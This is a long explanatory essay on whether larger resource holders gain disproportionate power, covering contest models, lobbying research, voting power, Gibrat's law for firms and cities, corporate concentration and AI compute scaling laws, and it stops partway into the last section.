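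Brian Roberson solved the game in 2006 for players with unequal forces. Suppose two holders, one with 80 units and the other with 20, compete for 20 equal prizes. The larger holder puts a random amount between 0 and 8 on each prize, with every amount equally likely, for an average of 4. The smaller holder puts nothing on about 15 prizes, chosen at random, and bids on the other five in the same way as the larger holder, also averaging 4 on each. On average it wins half of those five, which is 2.5 of the 20 prizes, or 12.5%.

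The smaller holder can't do better against this strategy. When the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8, each unit bid on a prize, up to 8, raises the chance of winning it by one eighth. Its 20 units therefore win at most 20/8 = 2.5 prizes on average, however it spreads them.

With enough prizes, the weaker side's expected share is half the ratio of its budget to the stronger side's. A holder with 40% of resources gets 33%, and a holder with 1% gets about 0.5%. Very small holders therefore keep about half their proportional share, even though the higher bid always wins. In a single contest with r = 2, a holder with 1% would keep about a hundredth of its proportional share.

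"Enough" prizes means more than twice the ratio of the larger budget to the smaller, or more than eight in the 20/80 case. With four or fewer, the larger holder can match its rival's whole budget on every prize, and it wins them all if it wins ties. The formula in Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, gives the smaller holder a share of 8% with five prizes, 11% with six and 12% with seven. The share reaches 12.5% with eight prizes and doesn't rise with more.

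A weak holder may therefore try to open new areas of competition. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) models a contest in which players can add battlefields before they fight. If their resources are unequal enough, the weaker player adds battlefields, and the stronger player never does.

The smaller holder must also keep its choices secret. If the larger holder learned which five prizes the smaller one had picked and how much it had bid on each, it could outbid it on all five for little more than 20. Secrecy protected the majority in the number-naming game behind Taylor's Theorem 1, and here it also protects the minority.

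Luck within each contest also helps the smaller holder. In a version Lawrence Friedman studied in 1958, r = 1 for each prize, so the smaller force can win it. Both players divide their resources in proportion to the prizes' values, and their expected shares equal their shares of resources, 20% and 80%. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric* (2026) analyses contests between unequal players with r no greater than 1 and calls the subject still understudied.

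### When prizes depend on one another

These results assume that each prize has its own value. Suppose instead that five contests together decide a single outcome, with r = 1, and that both sides spread their resources evenly across the contests. A holder with 20% of resources wins each contest with probability 0.2. Its chance of securing the outcome is 5.8% if it needs to win a majority of the contests and 67% if it needs to win just one.

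Both cases occur in practice. US presidential candidates need to win states that together give them a majority of electoral votes, while someone attacking a computer network may need only one unprotected weak point. The second case helps small holders, but mostly those who want to disrupt something rather than run it.

Concentration also fails if the larger holder can use the same resources everywhere. Kovenock and Roberson call such spending an infrastructure investment, and give the example of a high-tech command centre that supports every battlefield. If a holder could apply all 80 of its units to each prize, it would outbid a holder of 20 units for every prize, however many there were.

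### Niches and differing tastes

The second comedian earned nothing because everyone agreed about which show was better. Suppose 100,000 of the million viewers prefer the second comedian's style and value that show at $22, compared with $20 for the star's. Even if the star's show is free, the second comedian can charge them just under $2 each and earn almost $200,000. This niche lasts only while the difference in taste outweighs the difference in quality, so it would disappear if the star's show improved enough for these viewers to value it at more than $22.

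A niche also has to bring in enough to cover its fixed costs. If a show costs $300,000 to produce, this niche is too small, because it brings in almost $200,000. But if the whole market grows tenfold and tastes stay the same, the niche brings in almost $2 million while the production cost doesn't change. A larger market can therefore support more small sellers as well as raise the star's income. Television did not support enough small sellers to prevent the loss of local entertainment jobs, perhaps because early viewers had few channels to choose from.

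Wanting different things can protect holders in a similar way. If a holder with 20 cares only about two prizes that a holder with 80 considers worthless, the smaller holder can win both unopposed, whatever the exponent. Money doesn't offer this protection, because everyone can use it.

### Final prizes and repeated ones

A star's position may last only as long as the technology behind it. The organist Korla Pandit became a local favourite on a Los Angeles television station. The videotape recorder arrived in 1956 and let stations across the country broadcast the same recorded show, so filming moved to national centres. Pandit tried to become a national star and failed, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at events such as shopping-centre openings. Koenig found that the effect of local stations on top incomes had disappeared by 1970. The new technology gave outsiders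 another chance, but they were competing for a larger prize that fewer people could win.

Repetition reduces the role of luck. With r = 1, a holder with 20% of resources has an 80% chance of losing a single final prize. If there are instead 100 smaller prizes, and the holders' budgets are the same each time, it can expect to win 20, with a standard deviation of 4. But repetition does not remove the disadvantage of a high exponent. With r = 2, the same holder can expect to win about 6 of the 100 prizes, and its chance of winning as many as 20 is negligible.

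Budgets may change between contests, because the winner of one can use the prize in the next. If each prize adds one unit to the winner's budget and both sides commit their whole budget each time, the repeated contest is identical to the earlier urn model, with r in place of β. One side then eventually wins every remaining prize if r is above 1. A small holder therefore keeps a chance to recover over repeated contests only if r is low or its budget comes from something other than past wins.

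*Continuing Wars of Attrition* (McAfee, 2000) models two sides that fight repeatedly over territory or a market. As one side gets closer to losing everything, its chance of winning the next battle falls, even though both sides fight harder. In one kind of equilibrium they fight until one side has everything, and in the other they stop and the weaker side keeps what it has left.

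## Lobbying, agenda control and the writing of rules

The rules are fixed in Tullock's contest, but real holders also compete to change them. Tax rates, tariffs and licence requirements affect how much a firm earns from its existing resources, and firms pay lobbyists to persuade the officials who set them. Businesses accounted for 87% of US lobbying spending in 2019, according to *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024).

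A firm's political influence could grow faster than its resources for three reasons. Lobbying has start-up costs that may be worthwhile only for a large firm. A large firm gets more of the benefit when a rule helps its whole industry, so it has less reason to leave the lobbying to others. A favourable rule raises later profits, which the firm can spend on more lobbying.

### The cost of starting

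A firm new to lobbying has to find suitable lobbyists, teach them its business and learn which politicians to approach. If this costs $200,000 and success would raise the firm's profit by 0.1% of its sales, lobbying is profitable only for a firm with sales above $200 million.

Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, followed 3,260 listed US companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10% lobbied the federal government in any of those years, and their average sales were about four times those of the rest. A firm that lobbied in one year had a 92% chance of lobbying in the next. In a typical year, 96% of lobbying spending came from firms that had lobbied the year before.

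Whatever led a firm to lobby last year, such as a heavily regulated product, probably still applies this year, so this persistence doesn't prove that start-up costs matter. But when Kerr and colleagues tried to control for lasting differences between firms, having lobbied the year before still raised the chance of lobbying by 44 percentage points in one statistical model and 65 in another.

A sharp fall in the annual limit on H-1B visas, which let US firms hire skilled foreign workers, provided a more direct test in 2004. The limit fell because earlier legislation expired on a date already set in law, so that year's lobbying can't have caused the drop. In a group of firms likely to care about the change, the share lobbying on immigration rose from 6% to 12% within a year, the researchers reported on the economics website VoxEU. But most of the firms that began lobbying on immigration already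 lobbied on other issues. The change did not lead firms that weren't already lobbying to start, even those that relied heavily on the visas.

Most listed companies could nevertheless afford to lobby. Firms that began lobbying during the period and continued typically spent $74,000 in their first year and about $200,000 a year after that. Many of the 90% that did not lobby therefore probably expected to gain little from it. For a firm with $5 million in sales, however, $200,000 is 4% of sales, so its best option may be to join a trade association.

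### Who keeps the benefit

Suppose a rule costs $1 million in lobbying to win and raises an industry's profits by $10 million, divided in proportion to sales. A firm with 40% of the market gains $4 million, so it will pay the full cost itself if it has to. In an industry of 20 equal firms, each gains only $500,000, so none will pay unless others share the cost.

The concentrated industry is therefore more likely to get its rule, but its smaller firms also benefit. They collect $6 million without paying anything, while the leader nets $3 million. Size gives a firm an advantage over its rivals only if their interests differ, as they may when a rule raises fixed costs. A safety rule that costs every firm $1 million a year takes 0.2% of sales from a firm with $500 million in annual sales and 20% from one with $5 million. The large firm may want the rule because it may gain the small firm's customers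 if the small firm closes. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) models a conflict of this kind. In the model, regulation raises both fixed and marginal costs, and firms can lobby for stricter or looser rules.

Mergers help to test whether size itself leads to more lobbying, because they put the same resources under a single owner. Cowgill and colleagues added together the political spending of US companies that merged between 1999 and 2017, and compared the totals before and after. Lobbying rose by about $70,000 per half-year after the average merger. Since something else might have caused both the merger and the lobbying, they also made an estimate based on merger waves, which affect some industries more than others. This method gave an increase of $140,000 to $180,000. Across both methods, the increase was about 15% to 35% of the merging firms' usual spending.

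The increase was greater for large firms and for firms in the same industry, as the free-riding argument predicts. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and some of those estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cowgill and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from McCarty and Shahshahani, who in 2023 found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying. The merger results measure spending, and merged firms gain influence only if the extra lobbying works.

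Free-riding may also matter less than the example suggests. Huneeus and Kim (2018), in *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, found that the median lobbied bill in the US attracts only two interest groups. Firms often want something narrow, such as a policy on one product. A small firm that seeks a benefit for itself alone keeps all of it, just as a large firm would.

A firm's incentive to lobby alone should vary greatly between layers of the AI supply chain. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which equals 10,000 for a monopoly. Usage of leading AI models scores about 1,150, equivalent to roughly nine equal firms, while advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, equivalent to 1.2 equal firms. If a rule benefited every firm in a layer in proportion to its sales, one of nine equal model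 developers would get 11% of the benefit, while the leading packaging firm would get almost 90%. This is a prediction about incentives, since Akimitsu did not measure lobbying.

### Using the gains to lobby again

The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market power. Callander and co-authors modelled such a loop in 2022. In their model, the policymaker protects the established firm, and competition and innovation decline.

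For the loop to work, lobbying has to increase a firm's resources. Huneeus and Kim tested this using changes in congressional committee assignments. A firm's connection to a nearby politician becomes more valuable when that politician joins a committee that handles the firm's business, and firms presumably can't control these assignments. They estimated that 10% more lobbying raises revenue by 3%.

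That return is substantial, but too small for lobbying and revenue to keep raising each other without limit. Suppose a firm's revenue is k·L^e, where k reflects its other resources, L is its lobbying and e is the percentage gain in revenue from 1% more lobbying. If the firm always spends the same fraction of revenue on lobbying, its revenue ends up proportional to k^(1/(1−e)). The table shows the result for two firms whose other resources are split 60 to 40.

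| Revenue gain from 10% more lobbying | e | Larger firm's final share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% |
| 3% (Huneeus and Kim's estimate) | 0.3 | 64% |
| 6% | 0.6 | 73% |
| 9% | 0.9 | 98% |

At the estimated strength, the larger firm gains four percentage points and the process stops. Its lead would keep growing only if e were at least 1. These figures assume that the same estimate applies to firms of every size, that rivals' lobbying doesn't cancel out, and that lobbying rises in proportion to revenue. Among the firms that lobbied in Kerr and colleagues' data, however, the correlation between sales and lobbying spending was only 0.28.

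Lobbying could also pay by lowering a company's taxes. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) found that, for the average firm that lobbied, spending 1% more on lobbying was associated with an effective tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower the next year. This relationship can hold only for small changes, since otherwise a 30% increase in spending would correspond to a rate 15 to 48 points lower. Other research on US companies over a similar period found no discernible effect of political spending on tax rates.

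Italian data show a pattern similar to the one Zingales described. *Connecting to Power* reports that market leaders there were much more likely than their competitors to have political connections, but much less likely to innovate. Connected firms survived longer and grew more in employment and revenue, but not in productivity. But Lee and Lincoln (2020), in *Is Lobbying Valuable?*, found that US firms that lobbied had lower market values, even after they tried to account for differences in the kinds of firms that choose to lobby.

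There is even less agreement about the effect on the whole economy. In their 2018 draft, Huneeus and Kim estimated that lobbying reduced US productivity by 22% because it moved resources towards firms that were good at lobbying. In the version that Chile's central bank published, they estimated that eliminating lobbying would raise productivity by only 6%. According to Malkov (2021), in *Lobbying, Trade, and Endogenous Misallocation*, Jaedo Choi found instead that US productivity would be 4% to 7% lower without lobbying, because the most productive firms face the heaviest burdens and lobby to reduce them. It is therefore unclear whether large firms' gains from lobbying come from political privilege or from relief from bad policies.

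### Why firms spend so little

In 1972, Tullock asked why there was so little money in US politics when government decisions were worth so much. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) updated the question. Candidates, parties and other organisations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, and the government awarded $134 billion in defence contracts.

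If contributions had bought policy at anything like those prices, firms would have rushed to give more. But 40% of the 500 largest US companies had no political action committee (PAC), the type of fund that could pass their managers' donations to candidates. Only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the $10,000 legal limit. Individuals supplied most campaign money, in donations averaging about $115, which made politicians less dependent on any company. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that people mostly give to politics as they give to charity, without expecting a financial return.

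They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of how PAC contributions affect votes in Congress. Three out of four estimates showed no statistically significant effect or one in the wrong direction. Their own analysis used the US Chamber of Commerce's scores, from 0 to 100, for how often House members voted with business between 1978 and 1994. An additional $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most two points, while replacing a member with one from the other party changed the score by more than 30 points. When they compared each member's votes at different times, the effect of money disappeared.

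This is strong evidence that campaign donations do not routinely buy votes. It is weaker evidence about lobbying, on which US interests spend about nine times as much, by Kerr and colleagues' estimate. Lobbyists can also influence what a bill contains, or whether it reaches a vote, without changing how any member votes.

### How often the richer side wins

*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) studied outcomes rather than votes on 98 randomly chosen issues in US national policy. It used more than 300 interviews and data on the money, staff, members and government allies of over 1,200 organisations. The correlation between each of these resources and an organisation's success was below 0.10. Businesses did slightly better than other groups, but this advantage was not confined to the richest businesses.

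Organisations seldom lobby alone, so the researchers also compared whole sides. The side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on which resource they counted. UNC Endeavors, a university magazine, later reported that the finished study found no correlation between money spent and which side won.

The sides were often closely matched. Poorer citizens' groups joined richer companies that wanted the same outcome, and contributed members and public credibility. This makes the result hard to translate into a contest exponent. If the richer side typically had 55% of the money, it would win 55% of the time with an exponent of 1 and 60% of the time with an exponent of 2. The sides could be compared on at most 65 of the issues, so each percentage has a standard error of at least 6 points. The study is good evidence that the richer side does not win 80% of the time, but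 it can't show that influence is less than proportional to money.

The study also measured success in changing or defending existing policy, which may already favour the wealthy. "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it," Baumgartner said in AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*. A rich group can therefore be very influential without winning many changes.

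Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts this study with one by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared policy outcomes with the positions of 30 leading interest groups and ten industries that lobbied heavily. These positions predicted outcomes on more than 2,000 policy questions substantially better than public opinion did. Both findings can be true if size matters mainly among the very largest organisations, because a random sample of issues and organisations would include few such cases.

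### Votes that never matter

Even a guaranteed share of votes may carry no power. In 1958, the six members of the European Economic Community shared 17 votes in its Council. France, West Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Community's executive, the Commission, needed 12 votes to pass where the treaty allowed a majority decision.

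Luxembourg had 5.9% of the votes but no voting power on these proposals. It could change the result only if the countries in favour had exactly 11 votes without it, which was impossible because every other country had an even number of votes.

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, measures this kind of power. A member's score is the number of winning coalitions that would lose if that member left, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members. France, for example, is decisive in a coalition with West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands because the four together have exactly the 12 votes needed to win.

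| Country | Share of votes | Coalitions in which it is decisive | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |

Belgium and the Netherlands had more than their proportional share of power, so the rule did not simply favour large countries. When the Community expanded in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell to 2 out of 58, but it gained some power because a proposal now needed 41 votes and some of the other members together had exactly 40. If three holders have 49, 49 and 2 votes and a majority wins, any two of them can win together, so each has a third of the power. But if there are only two holders, with 60 and 40 votes, the larger has all the power.

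The index treats every coalition as equally likely, although some countries agree with each other much more often than others do. It also measures only the power to decide a vote. Luxembourg could still try to persuade the others, and it had a veto wherever the treaty required unanimity.

### Control of the agenda

Voting power also depends on who chooses what people vote on. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled this in 1978 with an official who makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Suppose a school board wants the largest possible budget. The median voter, whose choice decides the result, wants a budget of 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If voters reject the board's proposal, the budget is 60.

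The board can propose a budget of 139. That is 39 more than the median voter wants, but rejecting it would leave the budget 40 too low, so the proposal passes. If the default were 30, the board could get 169, because a worse alternative makes voters accept more. If it were 95, the board could get only 104. If voters could propose amendments, someone could offer the median voter's preferred budget of 100 and defeat any of these.

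The board needs no money or votes of its own to have this influence, because it alone has the right to make a proposal. Agenda control therefore favours large holders only if they are more likely to have that right or to persuade whoever has it. Leech and colleagues found that businesses had more than twice as much support as citizens' groups from the highest-ranking officials, such as party leaders and White House staff. But having more allies made a side significantly more likely to win only when the allies were mid-level rather than high-ranking.

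A campaign in 2000 to abolish a 3% US tax on telephone bills shows how control over timing can defeat even a well-funded coalition. Telephone companies paid for the campaign, nearly 100 groups supported it, and no organised group opposed it. Only two members of the House voted against the repeal bill. But Senate leaders had other priorities and postponed it until there was almost no time left. An attempt to pass it as part of a spending bill failed when the president vetoed that bill for other reasons, and the tax remained.

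Existing rules can also survive after their supporters lose their majority. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can usually protect a law they could no longer pass. This helps whoever won the earlier fight, whether a large company with a tax break or a small group with a legal exemption.

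## Whether large firms and cities grow faster

Shares stay stable only if growth does not depend on size, and in 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that this is true of firms. Economists usually test Gibrat's law with the regression

ln S₁ = α + β·ln S₀ + ε

where S₀ is a firm's size at the start of a period, S₁ is its size at the end, α reflects growth common to all firms and ε is luck. If β = 1, size makes no difference. If β is above 1, large firms pull away, and if it is below 1, small firms catch up. Leaving luck aside, a firm that starts ten times as large as another ends the period 10^β times as large.

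The table shows what happens to a tenfold gap if the same yearly coefficient applies for a long time.

| Yearly β | Ratio after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.998 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.002 | 10.5 | 12.7 | 16.6 |
| 1.01 | 12.7 | 44 | 507 |

A yearly coefficient of 1.002 would become 1.02 in a study that compared firms' sizes ten years apart, and a small sample could easily fail to distinguish that from 1. Most tests can therefore rule out rapid divergence but not slow divergence that matters over a century.

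### Unequal sizes without any advantage

Luck alone can produce a few very large firms and many small ones, so this pattern does not prove increasing returns. If a large population of firms start at the same size and each has an even chance of doubling or halving in every period, the largest 1% will hold 36% of their combined size after ten periods and 68% after 20. After ten periods, the average firm is 9.3 times its original size, but the median firm is no larger than when it started.

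All firms in this example always have the same prospects. The logarithm of a firm's size is a sum of many independent random changes, so it approaches a normal distribution, and size approaches a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Concentration keeps rising as long as the process runs. Economists therefore have to follow individual firms to find out whether size is an advantage.

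### Counting the firms that fail

In 1962, Edwin Mansfield tested Gibrat's law on almost all US firms in steel, oil refining and tyres, over several periods of about ten years between 1916 and 1957. Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik, in *Gibrat's Law*, describe three versions of his test. When he included every firm and counted a failure as growth of −100%, he rejected the law in 7 of 10 cases. Among survivors, he rejected it in 3 or 4, depending on the method. Among firms above the minimum efficient scale of their industry, his regressions were consistent with the law in all ten.

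Studies that leave out failed firms overstate the growth of small firms relative to large ones, because small firms fail more often. Suppose that 100 firms have ten employees each, and half of them double in size while the other half close. Total employment stays at 1,000, but growth measured only among the survivors would be 100%. This survivorship bias makes small firms appear to catch up when, as a group, they may only be holding their share.

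Fariñas and Moreno followed 1,971 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 1995 and found that, among the firms that survived, larger ones grew more slowly. When they also took failed firms into account, the differences in growth between size classes were no longer statistically significant.

*Tests of Alternative Theories of Firm Growth* (Evans, 1987) found that growth fell with both size and age among about 20,000 US manufacturing firms between 1976 and 1982. *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age* (Evans, 1987) covered 42,339 firms in 100 industries and found that growth fell with size in 89% of the industries. About a third of the young firms closed within four years, compared with 15% of the older ones. Evans adjusted for these closures and still found that smaller firms grew faster, though the effect weakened as size increased.

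Acs and Audretsch used the same database but counted closures as part of growth. They found no significant difference in average growth between size classes in 60% of 408 industries. Counting closures is more relevant to proportional influence, because a holder whose firm closes loses that part of its share, even if the firm would have grown had it survived.

Hall (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Size and Firm Growth*, studied 1,778 larger companies, all publicly traded US manufacturers. They made up only 1% of manufacturing firms but employed 90% of the sector's workers. Hall weakly rejected Gibrat's law for the smaller companies in this group and accepted it for the larger ones.

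In most studies from other countries, the law holds better above some modest size. In Italy, Bianco and Sestito accepted it for firms with more than 45 employees. A study of 66 Japanese regional banks from 1954 to 1993 produced coefficients between 0.940 and 1.016. Geroski and co-authors followed 147 large British companies for 30 years and found that they grew randomly and did not tend to converge on a common size.

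There is weak evidence that large firms grow faster. Singh and Whittington found that among 1,955 British companies that survived from 1948 to 1960, larger ones grew faster in 19 of 21 industries, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. They also found that companies that grew unusually fast in the first six years tended to do so again in the next six. This persistence can widen gaps in size even if being large gives no advantage, but past growth explained only about 5% of the variation in later growth.

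After reviewing about 60 studies, Santarelli and colleagues concluded that Gibrat's law is neither generally valid nor systematically rejected. It holds best among the largest firms and in some service industries. Bentzen and Tung (2023), in *Does firm size improve firm growth?*, conclude that the literature does not in general support the law. The two assessments differ less than they seem to, because most of the clear failures involve small or young firms.

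### Age instead of size

New firms are usually small, so unless a study controls for age, growth that comes from being new can look like an effect of small size. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2011), in *Who Creates Jobs?*, separated the effects of age and size using US census data with more than 70 million yearly observations of firms between 1992 and 2005.

They first sorted firms by employment at the start of each year, without considering age. The table shows how much faster each class grew than firms with at least 10,000 employees.

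| Employees at the start of the year | Extra yearly growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 18.9 |
| 5–9 | 6.2 |
| 10–19 | 3.4 |
| 20–49 | 1.9 |
| 50–9,999 | less than 1 |

Some of this advantage is a statistical illusion called regression to the mean. A firm that alternates between 9 and 11 employees is in the 5–9 class only in years when it is about to grow by 22%, and in the 10–19 class only when it is about to shrink by 18%. The firm has no lasting growth, but it makes the smaller class appear to grow faster. Haltiwanger and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting firms by their average size over the year, which made the small firms' advantage much smaller. When they also compared firms of the same age, they found no systematic relationship between size and growth.

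Start-ups accounted for most of the difference. US businesses added about 2.5 million jobs in 2005, but new firms added 3.5 million, so existing firms lost about a million. Many young firms closed, and those that survived grew quickly, a pattern the researchers call "up or out". Small, mature businesses lost jobs overall. So a small holder can't expect to catch up just because it is small, although it doesn't seem to fall behind for that reason either.

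### Steadier growth in large firms

Even when large and small firms grow at the same average rate, growth rates usually vary less among large firms. Hymer and Pashigian found this among the 1,000 largest US manufacturers between 1946 and 1955, and Mansfield found significantly less variation among the largest firms than among the smallest in 6 of 10 cases.

Steadiness is an advantage when growth compounds. Suppose a large firm grows by exactly 10% a year, while a small one has an even chance each year of growing by 50% or shrinking by 30%, which also averages 10%. After 20 years, the large firm is 6.7 times its original size. With ten good years and ten bad ones, the small firm is only 1.6 times its original size. The small firm has about a 75% chance of growing less than the large one over the whole period, but a small chance of enormous growth keeps their average growth equal. A real firm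 may also run out of cash after several bad years and miss the good years that follow.

Growth varies less in larger firms, but this variation falls more slowly with size than it would if a firm's departments grew independently. In that case, the growth of a firm with 100 equal departments would vary only a tenth as much as that of a single department. The decline is presumably slower because departments share managers, products and customers.

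### Cities

Cities are another test of whether larger size leads to faster growth. Eeckhout (2004), in *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities*, used the 2000 US census to study places of every size instead of just the largest. He found that growth was proportional to size and that city sizes followed a lognormal distribution, as Gibrat's law predicts.

In a comment on *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities*, Levy (2009) objected that the largest 0.6% of cities, home to more than 23% of the population, follow a power law, with more very large cities than a lognormal distribution predicts. Eeckhout (2009) replied that Levy's statistical method was unsound and that the lognormal fits the largest cities too. But a power law would not show that the largest cities grew faster. *Zipf's Law for Cities* shows that if cities obey Gibrat's law over some range of sizes, their distribution can converge to Zipf's law,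 a power law under which the second-largest city has half the population of the largest, the third-largest a third, and so on.

Ioannides and Overman examined US metropolitan areas from 1900 to 1990 and found that Gibrat's law broadly held, though growth varied somewhat with size. Michaels, Rauch and Redding found a clearer departure from the law when they included rural areas and went back to 1880. Among places of intermediate population density, denser ones grew faster. They traced this to the decline of farm employment, which slowed growth in less dense places because more of their people worked in agriculture. The denser places therefore pulled away for as long as workers were leaving farming, not simply because they were larger.

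City growth is nearly proportional even though workers in larger cities produce more, typically by a few per cent for each doubling of population, because higher rents and longer commutes can offset the higher wages. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 in a city of one million and $52,000 in a city of two million, but spends $2,000 more on rent and commuting in the larger one. The worker gains nothing by moving there. If the larger city's wage rose to $53,000, people would move in until higher land prices and longer commutes had used up the extra $1,000.

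A city's higher productivity can explain why it is large without making it grow faster. It grows relative to other cities when its productivity improves relative to theirs, and in Eeckhout's model those improvements are random. Landowners in a large city still collect part of the gain from increasing returns in production as higher rent, while the losses from congestion benefit nobody.

### A century of rising concentration

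The evidence for the US economy as a whole is less reassuring. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, used tax statistics to show that the largest 1% of corporations owned 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. The share of the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. The top 1% also increased its share of sales, from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018.

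The timing differed between industries, as the average asset share of the top 1% in each decade shows.

| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

For the share of the top 0.1% to rise from 47% to 88% in 87 years, the group's assets had to grow about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. This does not necessarily contradict Gibrat's law, because the members of the group changed as growing firms replaced shrinking ones. The doubling-and-halving example shows that luck alone can increase the share of whichever firms are currently the largest.

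Mergers may also explain part of the gap. When one company buys another, their assets become more concentrated even if neither business grows. Haltiwanger and colleagues deliberately excluded this effect by counting only jobs gained or lost at individual workplaces, so their finding does not rule out large firms gaining share through acquisitions.

A third difference is what researchers measure. The top 1% of firms by employment had 55% of US jobs in 1979 and around 60% in the 2010s, a much smaller rise than in assets or sales. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, a study of US industries since the 1980s by David Autor and co-authors, found that leading firms were producing more with fewer workers, a pattern known as "scale without mass". A test of Gibrat's law based on employment can miss this kind of growth. In a study of 5,913 Swedish firms, for example, Heshmati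 found that larger firms grew more slowly in employment but faster in sales.

Luck alone would not obviously explain why concentration rose first in manufacturing and later in services and trade. An earlier draft of *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* reported that concentration rose most in industries where companies invested more heavily in research and information technology, and that output also grew faster in these industries. Both patterns would be expected if fixed costs, such as software and research, became more important. But this is only a correlation, and growing industries may have more money to invest.

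### Disputes over measurement

National concentration can rise while customers get more choice. If two towns have one grocer each and a national chain opens a shop in both, the chain's national share rises, but each town now has two grocers. Kwon and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that concentration in particular products or places may have fallen as large firms expanded into more markets. The chain is still a serious rival to each local grocer, but its national share is weak evidence of whether it can raise prices in either town.

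A US manufacturer can increase its share of domestic production while losing customers to foreign competitors, so a measure of competition has to include imports and exclude exports. Trade is unlikely to explain the whole rise in concentration, because it rose strongly in manufacturing before globalisation accelerated in the 1970s.

Studies based on stock market data leave out private companies. In 2018, about 60 private US companies had larger sales than the 500th-largest company in Compustat, the standard database of listed firms. The tax data include private companies but don't show individual firms, so researchers cannot use them to measure how often the leaders change.

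Using a percentage could also mislead, because the number of corporations rose from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010. The top 1% grew from about 4,600 firms to 58,000. Kwon and colleagues checked this by looking at a fixed number of businesses, such as the 5,000 largest, and found similar trends in years with adequate data.

The largest 1% of corporations earned more profit per dollar of sales than the rest, but this gap did not noticeably widen over the century, even as concentration rose. If their growing share had brought steadily increasing market power, one would expect the gap to have widened, unless rising costs hid the change.

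### How close growth is to proportional

Employment growth among US firms with more than about 50 workers is very close to constant returns. Firms with 50 to 99 employees grew less than one percentage point a year faster than firms with at least 10,000, even before Haltiwanger and colleagues controlled for age. Since the larger firms had at least 100 times as many workers, this corresponds to a yearly β of about 0.998 or higher. Among firms with fewer than 50 workers, new firms that survive catch up quickly, but mature firms do not.

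The range is less clear for assets and sales. As a group, the top 0.1% of corporations, now several thousand firms, has gained on the rest for most of a century. Studies of only the 20 or so largest companies tend to find weaker trends. Being fairly large may therefore have become more valuable, with little added advantage for the very largest firms.

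## Diminishing returns to compute and the payoff to the best AI model

Fixed costs such as software and research may explain part of the rise in corporate concentration, and few fixed costs have grown as fast as the cost of training an AI model. Much of that cost is for computing power (compute). A developer that uses ten times as much compute as a rival gets a better model, but the model is usually far less than ten times better.

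### How compute reduces error

Researchers describe this relationship with a scaling law:

L = E + k·C^(−b)

Here L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and k and b are constants that researchers estimate from trained models. E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, k·C^(−b), is the reducible loss.

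*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate, based on the 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and co-authors, that a model's loss is 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155), where C is the number of operations used in training. More compute reduces only the second term, the reducible loss. Ten times the compute leaves about 70% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. A developer using 10^25 operations gets a total loss of 1.84, while a rival using a tenth as many gets 1.90.

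These figures describe an earlier way of building models, in which most of the compute went into predicting human text. The exponent was uncertain even then, since a 2020 study had put it at 0.057. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This can teach skills that human text doesn't contain, so a law about predicting text may not apply to them. Models also now use much more compute after training, because they reason for longer before they answer.

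### Why a gap in loss can close

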